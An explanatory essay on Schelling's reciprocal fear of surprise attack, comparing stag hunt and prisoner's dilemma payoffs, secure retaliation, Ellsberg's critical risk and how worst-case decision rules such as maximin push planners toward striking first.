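# Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack and First-Strike Incentives under Worst-Case Planning

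## How fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in game theory and military strategy that arises wherever striking first brings an advantage. Two sides that would both rather stay at peace may still fight because each suspects that the other is about to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two perfectly rational players could end up fighting for this reason.

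Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Either may still shoot, because the burglar may think the householder is about to fire, and the householder may think the burglar believes this. Whoever shoots will call it self-defence, which is only partly true, because the other man was also just trying to defend himself.

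In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Surprise pays. The man who shoots first is more likely to walk away.
2. So anyone who expects an attack has a reason to get his own in first, even if he would have preferred no attack at all.
3. The other side can work this out. It now has to fear an attack made out of fear, and that gives it a reason to strike as well.
4. The first side can work *that* out, and so on up the ladder.

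Nobody in this story has to want a fight. Schelling assumes that each side prefers no war to even a successful surprise attack. He worried that a temptation to strike first, too small to move anyone by itself, might grow as suspicions compounded, though his own model supports a more qualified conclusion than the story suggests. The same problem can arise without guns, as with business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, or gang members under police pressure, who may inform on the others for fear that the others will silence them first.

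The idea is much older than nuclear strategy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. He argued that men who distrust one another have no more reasonable way to be safe than "anticipation", which means mastering others before they can become dangerous. The distrust arises, in his account, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, so others who would happily have lived within modest bounds cannot survive for long by only defending themselves. Hobbes thought kings were always in this condition, since they have no power above them, and compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other.

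### Preemption, prevention and aggression

Hobbes's "anticipation" covers two motives that strategists now distinguish. *Preemption* means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. *Prevention* means attacking now because one expects to be weaker later, though no attack is imminent. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy separates them by what the attacker wants. The preemptor does not want war but thinks he has no choice, while the preventer wants war soon to avoid the risk of fighting on worse terms later.

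Israel's attack on Egypt on June 5, 1967 is the standard example of preemption, although some writers class it as prevention. Levy's example of prevention is Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was motivated by worry about what Iraq might be able to do in later years. Plain aggression requires neither kind of fear. In his lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (2023), the economist Sandeep Baliga quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who saw the Second World War as a failure to deter an attack that Hitler had planned, rather than a spiral of mutual hostility.

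An attacker's account is poor evidence of which kind of attack it made. In 1939, Germany presented its invasion of Poland as defensive and faked a Polish raid as evidence. A better test is what would have stopped the attack. Convincing proof that no attack was coming would satisfy a preemptor. It would do little to reassure a state worried about the balance of power five years later, and an aggressor would welcome it. Motives also mix. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient, and prefers to speak of preventive motives rather than preventive wars. The same caution seems wise with preemption.

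### The game as a table

Game theorists write a situation like the burglar's as a small table of payoffs. The easiest example comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) values a share of the stag at 4, a hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, and waiting for the stag alone at 0.

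| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The first hunter picks a row and the second picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. Each box lists the first hunter's payoff, then the second's. A payoff measures how much a hunter values a result compared with the other results open to him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, payoffs cannot be compared between people, so a 4 for each hunter does not mean that both value the result equally.

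A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. Comparing the rows in each column gives the first hunter's best replies. If his partner hunts stag, he gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so he should hunt stag. If his partner hunts hare, he gets 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so he should hunt hare. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only his own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first.

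In the stag hunt, hunting stag corresponds to holding fire and hunting hare to attacking. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, whereas an attacker usually does better against an unprepared enemy than against one who is also attacking. Skyrms still counts a game as a stag hunt if this difference is small. Peace is then an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone, but war is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to attack does best to attack too.

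The table also shows how much doubt it takes to make a hunter give up the stag for the hare. Suppose the first hunter thinks there is a probability *q* that his partner will desert. Waiting for the stag is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, and the hare is worth a certain 3. The two are equal when *q* is one quarter, and above that he should take the hare, even though he would prefer the stag. The corresponding figure in a conflict is the *tipping point*, the probability of being attacked above which striking first is the better choice.

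People often describe such conflicts as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. With the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numbers, and the choices relabelled for an armed standoff, it looks like this:

| | Second side: hold | Second side: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: hold** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First side: attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, attacking is better whatever the other side does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other side holds, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. The only equilibrium is mutual attack, which both sides like less than mutual restraint. Fear plays no role, because a side certain of the other's peaceful intentions would still attack. Whether fear matters depends on whether a successful surprise attack is better or worse than peace. In the burglar story it is worse, and in Schelling's own table it is worth only half as much as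 peace.

The prospect of future dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players have only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then never again. Two players using the second strategy can expect 7.5 each over the whole run, while a constant defector who meets one can expect 7, so conditional cooperation is a best reply to itself. The prospect of further rounds helps much less when the first strike might destroy the other side, because there may be no later round in which to punish the attacker.

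Expecting an attack can also be a reason to back down. Baliga compares the stag hunt with chicken, a game in which a clash is so damaging that yielding is the best reply to aggression, and fear therefore deters. So the argument about the burglar requires more than fear and an advantage in surprise. It also requires that fighting be a better response to an attack than giving way, which is less obvious the more destructive the war would be.

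### Security and retaliation

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) points out that states face a *security dilemma* that Rousseau's hunters do not: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any other coastal country or cut off its trade.

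*Secure retaliation* is the ability to strike back with full effect after being struck first. When both sides have it and know that they both do, striking first gains very little, so neither side has much reason to strike or to expect the other to.

Schelling uses the revolver of the Old West to illustrate a situation in which neither side can be sure of striking back. It let either man kill the other without ensuring that both would die. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, there would be no point in drawing first. Jervis similarly observes that states able to survive a surprise attack can wait to see what an ambiguous move means. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not, because it would already have been in serious danger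 by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear.

Schelling argued that large missile forces on both sides can be more stable than small ones, because neither side can easily build or hide enough extra missiles to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate properly, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling considered this calculation too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that reducing the number of weapons doesn't necessarily reduce the temptation to strike.

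### Planning for the worst

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Jervis reprints the reasoning. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but be otherwise no worse off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favored building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

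This is close to *worst-case planning*, which means choosing an action by its worst possible result rather than its average result. Britain was exposed to the worst outcome on the list only if it left the railway unbuilt. A worst-case planner doesn't need to ask how likely the Russian railway is. In the stag hunt, as Skyrms says, a pessimist who always expects the worst hunts hare. He will do so however reliable his partner has been, so the tipping point of one quarter doesn't affect his choice.

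Worst-case reasoning makes sense in chess, where your opponent is trying to leave you with as little as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern recommended a version of it for games like this, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as finding the least that each option can bring, then taking the option where that least is largest. In a stag hunt, however, a partner who deserts gives up his own share of the stag, so a hunter who plans as though his partner were out to ruin him is wrongly treating him as an enemy.

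Still, the designer of an automated agent might reasonably want one that plans for the worst. Planning for the average outcome requires probabilities, and there may be no trustworthy ones for rare disasters. A worst-case guarantee requires only a list of the things that could happen, and a tester can check the agent against that list. Such an agent will also refuse a gamble with a good average outcome but a small chance of catastrophe, which is probably what most people would want from the software that controls a train's brakes. When that software is uncertain, it stops the train and the passengers are late. Worst-case planning becomes a problem when the action that looks safe to the agent would hurt someone else, who can anticipate it.

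The payoffs largely determine how much fear is enough to make attack the best reply, but the source of that fear is harder to identify. Jervis asks why a hunter should ever doubt a partner who also wants the stag, and suggests that the partner may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or may doubt another member of the party. Voicing any of these doubts makes desertion more likely. Between armed opponents there is always some chance of an *unprovoked attack*, one caused by hostility, error or accident rather than fear, so each side has a real reason to be afraid. A faulty radar, a suspicious adviser, or the knowledge that the other side has handed the decision to a machine that plans for the worst can add to that fear.

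## Schelling's 1958 game: when rational fear does and does not spread

In early 1958, Schelling built a game to test the idea, suggested by the burglar story, that small fears of attack multiply until two men with very little to fear at the start end up shooting. In the game, fear either makes both sides attack or makes no difference to what they decide. Many retellings leave this out. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, credits Schelling with the view that a little nervousness can be contagious enough to make a peaceful equilibrium crumble. Schelling did begin with that idea, but his first model did not support it.

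### He thinks we think

Schelling's first attempt was to write the spiral out as a list of probabilities. The first, P₁, is the chance that the other side really prefers to attack. P₂ is the chance that the other side thinks *this* side really prefers to attack, P₃ the chance that the other side thinks this side suspects it of wanting to, and so on. The overall chance of an attack would then be

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

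He gave this up because no rule generates the terms. A player cannot work out P₃ from P₁ and P₂, so he has to guess each term separately, and he can list only as many as he has the time and stamina for. The total also depends heavily on the guesses. If every term is 5 per cent, the total passes 40 per cent at the tenth term and keeps climbing towards certainty. If the first term is 5 per cent and each later one is half the one before, the total never reaches 10 per cent.

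One could design special games in which a rule sets each term. For example, a roulette wheel might decide what each player learns about the other's preferences, and then what each learns about what the other has learned. Schelling doubted that such games would reveal much about the general problem. He wanted a game that started from one or two numbers and derived each side's expectations from the other's.

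### The payoff table and the tipping point

Schelling set the payoffs at 1 for peace and 0 for simultaneous attack. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim.

| | Second side: hold | Second side: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: hold** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **First side: attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The first-strike advantage is *h*, which is 0.5 here, and the chance that the second side attacks is *p*. The first side can use these to calculate the average payoff of each choice.

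1. If it attacks, it gets *h* when the second side holds and 0 when the second side attacks. The average is (1 − *p*) × *h*.
2. If it holds, it gets 1 when the second side holds and −*h* when the second side attacks. The average is (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h*.
3. Holding is better when (1 − *p*) − *ph* is greater than *h* − *ph*. The term *ph* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 1 − *p* > *h*.
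4. So holding is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*.

This tipping point is one half in Schelling's table, so the first side should hold unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If *h* is only 0.2, the tipping point is 0.8, and a side should hold even when it thinks the chance of an attack is three in four. If *h* is 0.9, a chance of just over one in ten is enough to justify striking first, because a side that attacks by mistake loses only 0.1, while one that holds by mistake loses 0.9. Neither side has become more hostile, and both still prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

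The simple formula assumes that the victim loses exactly as much as the attacker gains. In a footnote Schelling gives a more general rule. A side should hold if the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses a different table, which assigns 4 to peace, 2 to mutual war and, in a one-sided attack, 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Converted to Schelling's scale, a successful surprise is again worth 0.5, but its victim gets minus 1. The two losses are therefore 0.5 and 1, so the critical odds are one to two, and the tipping point drops from a probability of one half to one third. If the victim's payoff were minus 9.5, the tipping point would be 5 per cent.

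The loss from wrongly holding is the difference between suffering a surprise attack and fighting on even terms. This difference can be small even in a terrible war, if the country would be ruined either way. It would then take a great deal of fear to make attacking the better choice.

### Adding the chance of an unprovoked attack

So far *p* could be anything. To find out where it comes from, Schelling made two assumptions about behaviour. First, both sides will choose mutual restraint if they can see that it is the best outcome for both. Second, each side may attack anyway, with a probability P that both sides know. He left open what P stands for. It might be the chance that a leader is irrational, that a government prefers war, or that somebody launches the force by accident. He also suggested thinking of two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, with P as the chance that a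 man one watchman meets is a burglar and not his colleague.

A side that decides to hold therefore holds only with probability 1 − P, which changes every box in the table except mutual attack. Suppose P is 0.2 for each side and both decide to hold. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and that outcome is worth 1. Each side has a 0.16 chance of attacking alone, worth 0.5 to it, and a 0.16 chance of being attacked alone, worth −0.5, so these cancel. The remaining outcome, mutual attack, has a probability of 0.04 and is worth 0. Each side can therefore expect 0.64. If the first side attacks on purpose while the second tries to hold, the attack achieves surprise with probability 0.8 and is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

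*Chance of unprovoked attack: 0.2 for each side*

| | Second side: decides to hold | Second side: attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: decides to hold** | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **First side: attacks** | 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth less than before, because each side faces a 20 per cent chance of the other attacking regardless. But it is still the best outcome for both, and by the first assumption both choose it. The chance that at least one side attacks is 36 per cent, the same as if neither had considered the other's fears.

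Now let the first side remain steady, at 0.2, and make the second side reckless, at 0.8.

*Chance of unprovoked attack: 0.2 for the first side, 0.8 for the second*

| | Second side: decides to hold | Second side: attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: decides to hold** | −0.14, 0.46 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **First side: attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

The steady side now does better by attacking whatever the reckless side decides. If the reckless side decides to hold, attacking gives the steady side 0.1 rather than minus 0.14. If the reckless side decides to attack, it gives 0 rather than minus 0.4. The reckless side would still prefer that both hold, since that gives it 0.46, while attacking would give it only 0.4. But it knows that its own unreliability has frightened the steady side into attacking, so it deliberately attacks too, in self-defence.

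When both sides are reckless, each has reason enough to attack without considering what the other will decide.

*Chance of unprovoked attack: 0.8 for each side*

| | Second side: decides to hold | Second side: attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: decides to hold** | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **First side: attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be slightly better off if they could commit to holding, but because they can't, they attack and get nothing. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of Schelling's model, describes the game as becoming a prisoner's dilemma once either side's probability passes the limit. Strictly, both sides' probabilities must pass it. If only one side is reckless, that side still prefers to hold if it can count on the other to hold. Wilson also points out that Jervis goes further and credits Schelling with analysing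 surprise attack as a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, although Schelling's initial table is much closer to a stag hunt.

### All or nothing

In each of these tables, if both sides' P is below 1 − *h*, neither decides to attack, and the danger stays at its original level. If either side's P is above 1 − *h*, both attack. Fear therefore never turns a small chance of attack into a somewhat larger one. When the two probabilities differ, the smaller one has no influence on the decision, even if the larger is only slightly above 1 − *h*.

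The outcome changes abruptly at the limit. If the first side's P is 0.2 and the second side's is just below one half, mutual restraint is worth about 0.25 to the first side and 0.55 to the second. Once the second side's P rises past one half, both sides attack and both get 0.

This also rules out the higher rounds of worry in the burglar story, as long as both men calculate and know the chances. If the burglar is likely enough to shoot out of malice that the householder should fire, the householder already has his reason and need not ask what the burglar thinks he thinks. Otherwise the householder has no reason to fire. The burglar can work that out, so he need only fear the small chance that the householder will fire for no reason.

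An advantage in surprise therefore does not by itself make peace fragile. With *h* at 0.5 and P at 0.2, surprise is valuable, but neither player attacks to gain it. The political scientist Robert Powell (1989) reached a similar conclusion in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, which studies games that are completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. He identified four general conditions that guarantee such stability, and argued that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors.

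According to Wilson, Schelling was disappointed that the game gave all-or-nothing results, because he had wanted fear to vary by degrees. So he looked for what would have to change for fear to build up gradually. One possibility is that people act out of nervousness. Suppose each man's chance of firing is 10 per cent plus half of whatever chance he thinks the other has of firing. Both start at 10 per cent, but as each responds to the other's chance of firing, they rise to 15, then 17.5, and eventually settle at 20. Their fear of each other has doubled the danger. Fear can build up this way because neither man decides whether to fire, and he only becomes more or less likely to do it.

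A calculating player has no obvious reason to behave like this, because he would compare his two options and take the better one. But a committee might, if its members have different thresholds for attacking and the result of a vote depends partly on who turns up. A greater threat then makes a majority for attack more likely but not certain. Schelling's second model gets the same effect from warning systems that can give false alarms. In both cases, the spiral requires something other than a single player who knows the risks and picks the best reply.

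### Taking turns

The all-or-nothing result might appear only because both sides choose once, at the same moment, whereas real suspicion builds up over time. Schelling therefore tried a version in which the sides take turns, with each turn representing one more round of "he thinks we think".

Such a game can be solved by working backwards from the last turn. Suppose the second side has that turn. Nobody can attack it afterwards, so it has nothing to fear and decides to hold, though it may still attack with probability P. At the turn before, the first side knows this and weighs P against the value of striking now. One turn earlier, the second side knows what the first side will decide and makes the same comparison. The earlier the turn, the more chances there are of an unprovoked attack later. If at any turn these chances add up to enough to make a side strike, the side moving just before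 expects the attack and strikes first. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so whoever has the opening turn attacks at once. If the chances never add up to enough, neither side decides to attack at any turn.

Adding turns can therefore be dangerous, but only if each turn brings a new risk. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 20 per cent at every turn, the total chance is 49 per cent over three turns and 59 per cent over four, so the fourth turn takes it over Schelling's limit of one half. If the total is fixed at 20 per cent and spread over ten turns, the chance at each turn is only about 2.2 per cent. Each side has to worry about the total, which has not changed. Schelling concluded that the number of turns then makes no difference, and that extra cycles of suspicion have no effect on their own.

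Schelling's argument is a little loose where he carries over the limit of 1 − *h* from the simultaneous game. When the sides take turns, striking is more attractive because the opponent must wait and surprise is certain. With one turn each and *h* at 0.5, the first side should attack if the second side's P is above one third, not one half. In longer games, the exact limit also depends somewhat on the order in which accidents could happen. The pattern still holds that there is either a deliberate attack at the first opportunity or no deliberate attack at all.

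### Gaining by giving up surprise

A side can sometimes do better in this game by making itself worse at attacking. Schelling's example keeps the first side's P at 0.2 and sets the second side's at 0.6, which is above the limit of one half. If both sides held, the first would expect 0.12 and the second 0.52. But the first side would get 0.2 by striking while the second held, so it strikes. The second side knows this and attacks too, and both end up with 0.

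Now suppose the first side cannot surprise anybody. Its attacks always meet a prepared opponent and are worth 0. Holding is worth 0.08 to it instead of 0.12, because it no longer benefits from its own accidental attacks. That is still better than striking, so it holds. The second side no longer has to fear a deliberate attack, so it holds too. The first side gains 0.08 despite losing the ability to surprise, and the second side gains 0.56.

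The trick works because the first side was motivated partly by self-defence and partly by the prospect of catching the other side unprepared. Without that prospect, its motive is too weak for it to attack. With *h* at 0.5, the trick works only if the other side's P is between one half and two thirds. Below one half, the first side would not have attacked anyway. Above two thirds, the other side is so likely to attack that waiting is worse than fighting on even terms, so even a side with no hope of surprise will strike.

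Less drastic steps can also help. If a surprise attack by either side succeeds only with probability Q, its expected value is Q × *h*, and the tipping point rises to 1 − Q*h*. Peace can then hold even between sides that would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace. If such an attack is worth 1.5 and always works, both sides strike. If it works only four times in ten, its expected value is 0.6, and neither side will strike unless the chance of being attacked is above 0.4.

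Schelling concluded that a country might want to pay for its enemy's alarm system. He compared this to two business partners who do not quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) presents cooperation with potential enemies against surprise attack as part of military policy, not a renunciation of it.

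A country that secretly gives up its capacity for surprise attack weakens itself without reassuring its enemy. Although secrecy is usually an asset in war, a country that is not preparing an attack should want its enemy to be able to verify that. Schelling saw this reasoning in President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for preventing surprise attack. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, an online essay about the book, quotes Schelling's report of a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that one might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, since they may be the only people who can convince their own government that no attack is on the way.

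### Whether the other side will choose peace

The all-or-nothing result depends on each side knowing two things about the other, one of which is the value of P. Schelling made P public because he would otherwise have had to specify what each side guesses about it, what each guesses the other guesses, and so on, which is the endless list he had just rejected. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of fear, but it is hard to imagine a government whose P is publicly known. Schelling himself argues in the preceding chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and how forceful particular advisers are. A government that works like this does not know its own P, let alone its enemy's. Game theorists in 1958 had no proper tools for the separate problem of what happens when each side has private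 information.

The result also depends on both sides picking the better equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, peace is not the only one. In Schelling's original table, a side that is certain of being attacked gets 0 by attacking and minus 0.5 by holding, so mutual attack is also an equilibrium, and it remains one for any positive *h*. If each side is certain that the other will attack, both will attack, and both beliefs will prove correct. Schelling's first assumption rules this out by stipulation. He thought it a modest demand on rational players, although he conceded that it becomes questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that not all game theorists share his view that peace is the most plausible outcome.

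He also thought that talking would help, because if the householder and the burglar could check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have any incentive to cheat. This is true if each believes the other. But the mathematician Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 prize with Schelling, pointed out a difficulty with such agreements. In Schelling's table, a side that plans to attack gets 0.5 if its opponent holds and 0 otherwise. It wants its opponent to hold just as much as a peaceful side does and will promise peace just as readily, so its promise is no evidence of what it will do. A hare hunter in the stag hunt that Skyrms describes has no such reason to mislead his partner, because he gets his hare whatever the partner does.

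Experiments lend this argument some support. In the simple two-player coordination games studied in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, play drifted towards the worse equilibrium when players could not communicate. Communication moved play towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile in games where each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice. An armed standoff in which a surprise attack gives an advantage is a game of this kind.

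The table also shows how much mistrust is compatible with peace. Let *d* be the first side's estimate of the chance that the second side has lost faith in peace and will strike deliberately. The second side then stays peaceful only if it neither strikes deliberately nor attacks unprovoked, which has probability (1 − *d*)(1 − P). The first side should hold if this is greater than *h*. With *h* at 0.5 and P at 0.2, it should hold as long as *d* is below 37.5 per cent. If P is 0.4, still under Schelling's limit, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. With *h* at 0.9 and P at only 0.05, it is a little over 5 per cent. By Schelling's rule, neither side should attack in any of these cases. But if both sides' suspicions rise above these thresholds, both will attack, even though their weapons and the risk of an unprovoked attack have not changed.

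## The same game played by worst-case planners

The players in Schelling's game judge each option by its average result, so a small danger of attack stays small. With the same payoffs and the same chance of an unprovoked attack, a worst-case planner may attack when Schelling's player would not.

### Four decision rules

*Maximin*, the strictest worst-case rule, picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad and ignores probabilities. In Schelling's table, the worst result of holding is −*h* and the worst result of attacking is 0, so a maximin planner attacks whenever *h* is above 0. If *h* is 0.01, surprise is almost worthless, and a player that compares average payoffs would hold unless it was 99 per cent sure of being attacked. The maximin planner still attacks, giving up 0.99 if the other side holds to avoid losing 0.01 if the other side attacks.

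*Minimax regret* also uses no probabilities, but it compares options by regret instead of by result. Regret is the gap between what a side got and the most it could have got had it known the other side's choice.

1. If the other side holds, the right choice was to hold. A side that attacked regrets 1 − *h*.
2. If the other side attacks, the right choice was to attack. A side that held regrets *h*.

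A planner following the rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it attacks when *h* is above 0.5. In Schelling's own table, *h* is exactly 0.5 and the two options tie. A planner willing to randomize can do better by attacking with probability *h*. In Schelling's table that means tossing a coin, which cuts the planner's largest expected regret from 0.5 to 0.25. This is odd advice for the commander of a missile force, who would attack one time in ten even with *h* at 0.1.

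Many planners have some idea of the danger but don't trust a single figure. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack somewhere between 5 and 60 per cent. A cautious planner can judge each option by its lowest average result across that range. Both options get worse as an attack becomes more likely, so the lowest average is at the top of the range. At 60 per cent, with *h* at 0.5, attacking is worth 0.2 and holding is worth 0.1, so the planner attacks. A planner who used the midpoint of 32.5 per cent would hold, because attacking is worth about 0.34 there and holding about 0.51.

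In general, the planner with a range attacks when the top of the range is above 1 − *h*, regardless of the bottom. One alarming report that raises the top from 45 to 55 per cent is therefore enough to start a war, even if good news has lowered the bottom from 5 per cent to zero.

All four rules turn out to use Schelling's tipping point. They differ in the chance of attack that they compare with it.

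| Rule | Acts as if the chance of attack were | Attacks when |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | the best estimate, *p* | *p* is above 1 − *h* |
| Range of probabilities | the top of the range | the top is above 1 − *h* |
| Minimax regret (without randomising) | one half | *h* is above 0.5 |
| Maximin | certainty | *h* is above 0 |

A planner can also mix the rules. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, model a hacker who knows little about the network under attack and weighs a best guess, a best case and a worst case together. In Schelling's table, pessimism in such a blend raises the probability the planner acts on, just as evidence of an attack would. For example, a planner might think an attack is 10 per cent likely and give that estimate a weight of 0.4, the worst case 0.54 and the best case 0.06. The planner would then act as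 if the chance of attack were 58 per cent, and would strike.

The same researchers found that programs trained to defend a simulated network against a worst-case attacker settled on poorer strategies. A needless response in that setting deprives the defender of some use of its own computers, but in an armed standoff it starts a war.

### When caution helps

Worst-case planning is not always harmful. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) model games in which each player expects the others to play an equilibrium but guards against the worst departure from it within an adjustable margin. With no margin, this gives the ordinary equilibria, and with the largest margin, everyone plays maximin. When the opponent has only two options, the margin amounts to a range of probabilities.

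One example is a family waiting to cross a road as a driverless car approaches. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. In one ordinary equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which is disastrous if the family steps out. If both sides play maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. For margins between 11 and 65 percentage points, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits. Once about 3 per cent of families step out unexpectedly, slowing down is also better for the car on average than keeping its speed. In two other games, one about inspecting an employee's work and one about contributing to a public good, a moderate margin raised both players' payoffs.

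Under the same definition, peace in Schelling's table is an equilibrium only while the margin is below 1 − *h*, whereas mutual attack is an equilibrium at every margin. If each side also has a 20 per cent chance of attacking unprovoked, a margin of just over 30 points is enough to end the peace when *h* is 0.5. This result is worse than the car's partly because Schelling's sides have no option like slowing down. More importantly, a cautious car makes the road safer for the family, but a side that attacks to protect itself brings about its opponent's worst case.

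### How the rule spreads

The possibility of facing a maximin planner can also lead players who don't use the maximin rule to attack each other. Suppose a side cannot tell which rule its opponent follows, and a share *q* of possible opponents are maximin planners, all of whom attack. Even if everyone else holds, the chance of being attacked is *q*, so a player who compares averages should attack once *q* is above 1 − *h*. That threshold is 50 per cent in Schelling's table and 10 per cent when *h* is 0.9. If the remaining opponents each have a 20 per cent chance of attacking unprovoked, the threshold in Schelling's table falls to 37.5 per cent.

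Schelling could not get fear to build up between two players who calculate and know the risks. It can build up in stages among players who follow different rules. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and every player knows the following shares:

1. Maximin planners make up 20 per cent of players. They attack whatever they expect.
2. Another 35 per cent estimate the danger and add a safety margin of 35 points. They know that at least 20 per cent of opponents will attack, so the top of their range is 55 per cent or more, and they attack too.
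3. The remaining 45 per cent compare averages. A danger of 20 per cent would not have moved them, but they now face one of 55 per cent, so they also attack.

Any two players will then fight, even two who compare averages. If the second group had also compared averages, only the original 20 per cent would have attacked.

Making the rule public doesn't help, because a side known to use maximin is certain to attack, and the best reply to a certain attack is to attack. Two maximin planners each get 0 when they could each have had 1. Afterwards, each can cite the other's attack as proof that it was right to assume the worst.

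### Ellsberg's critical risk

Planners at RAND had a version of the tipping point for real weapons by 1960. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the nuclear standoff to a choice between "strike" and "wait" for the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country has three payoffs, for no all-out war, for striking first and for being struck first, along with an estimate of how likely the other is to strike. Ellsberg called the probability at which striking and waiting are equally good the *critical risk*:

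critical risk = (no war − striking first) ÷ (no war − being struck first)

With Schelling's numbers this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. It is lower than Schelling's one half because a country that strikes in Ellsberg's scheme gets the full benefit of striking first even if its opponent was about to strike too. Schelling's game with alternating turns has the same limit for the same reason.

Ellsberg used the critical risk to judge weapons, including a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. These missiles would add little to retaliation, because a surprise attack could easily destroy them, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Being struck first would therefore become much worse for the Soviet Union. If that payoff fell from −0.5 to −1.5, with the others unchanged, the Soviet critical risk would drop from one third to one fifth. The missiles would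 also make striking first more attractive to the United States, which would give the Soviet Union more reason to fear an attack. Submarines, bombers kept in the air and mobile missiles have the opposite effect, because they survive an attack and add little to a first strike.

Ellsberg's measures can have a partial effect. A country with a critical risk of 20 per cent might strike after an ambiguous warning, while one with a critical risk of 90 per cent would wait. A maximin planner strikes in both cases, because striking first is still better than being struck first. Making surprise less profitable doesn't change this planner's decision unless it completely removes the advantage of striking first.

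### Secure retaliation

In theory, the advantage disappears when both sides can retaliate fully. Suppose every kind of war is equally ruinous and worth −1, and peace is still worth 1.

| | Second side: hold | Second side: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **First side: hold** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **First side: attack** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

A player who compares average payoffs holds unless an attack is certain, since only holding offers a chance of peace. A planner who considers a range of probabilities also holds, unless the range includes certainty. Minimax regret favours holding too, because attacking a peaceful opponent carries a regret of 2, while holding carries none, as attacking would never have gone better.

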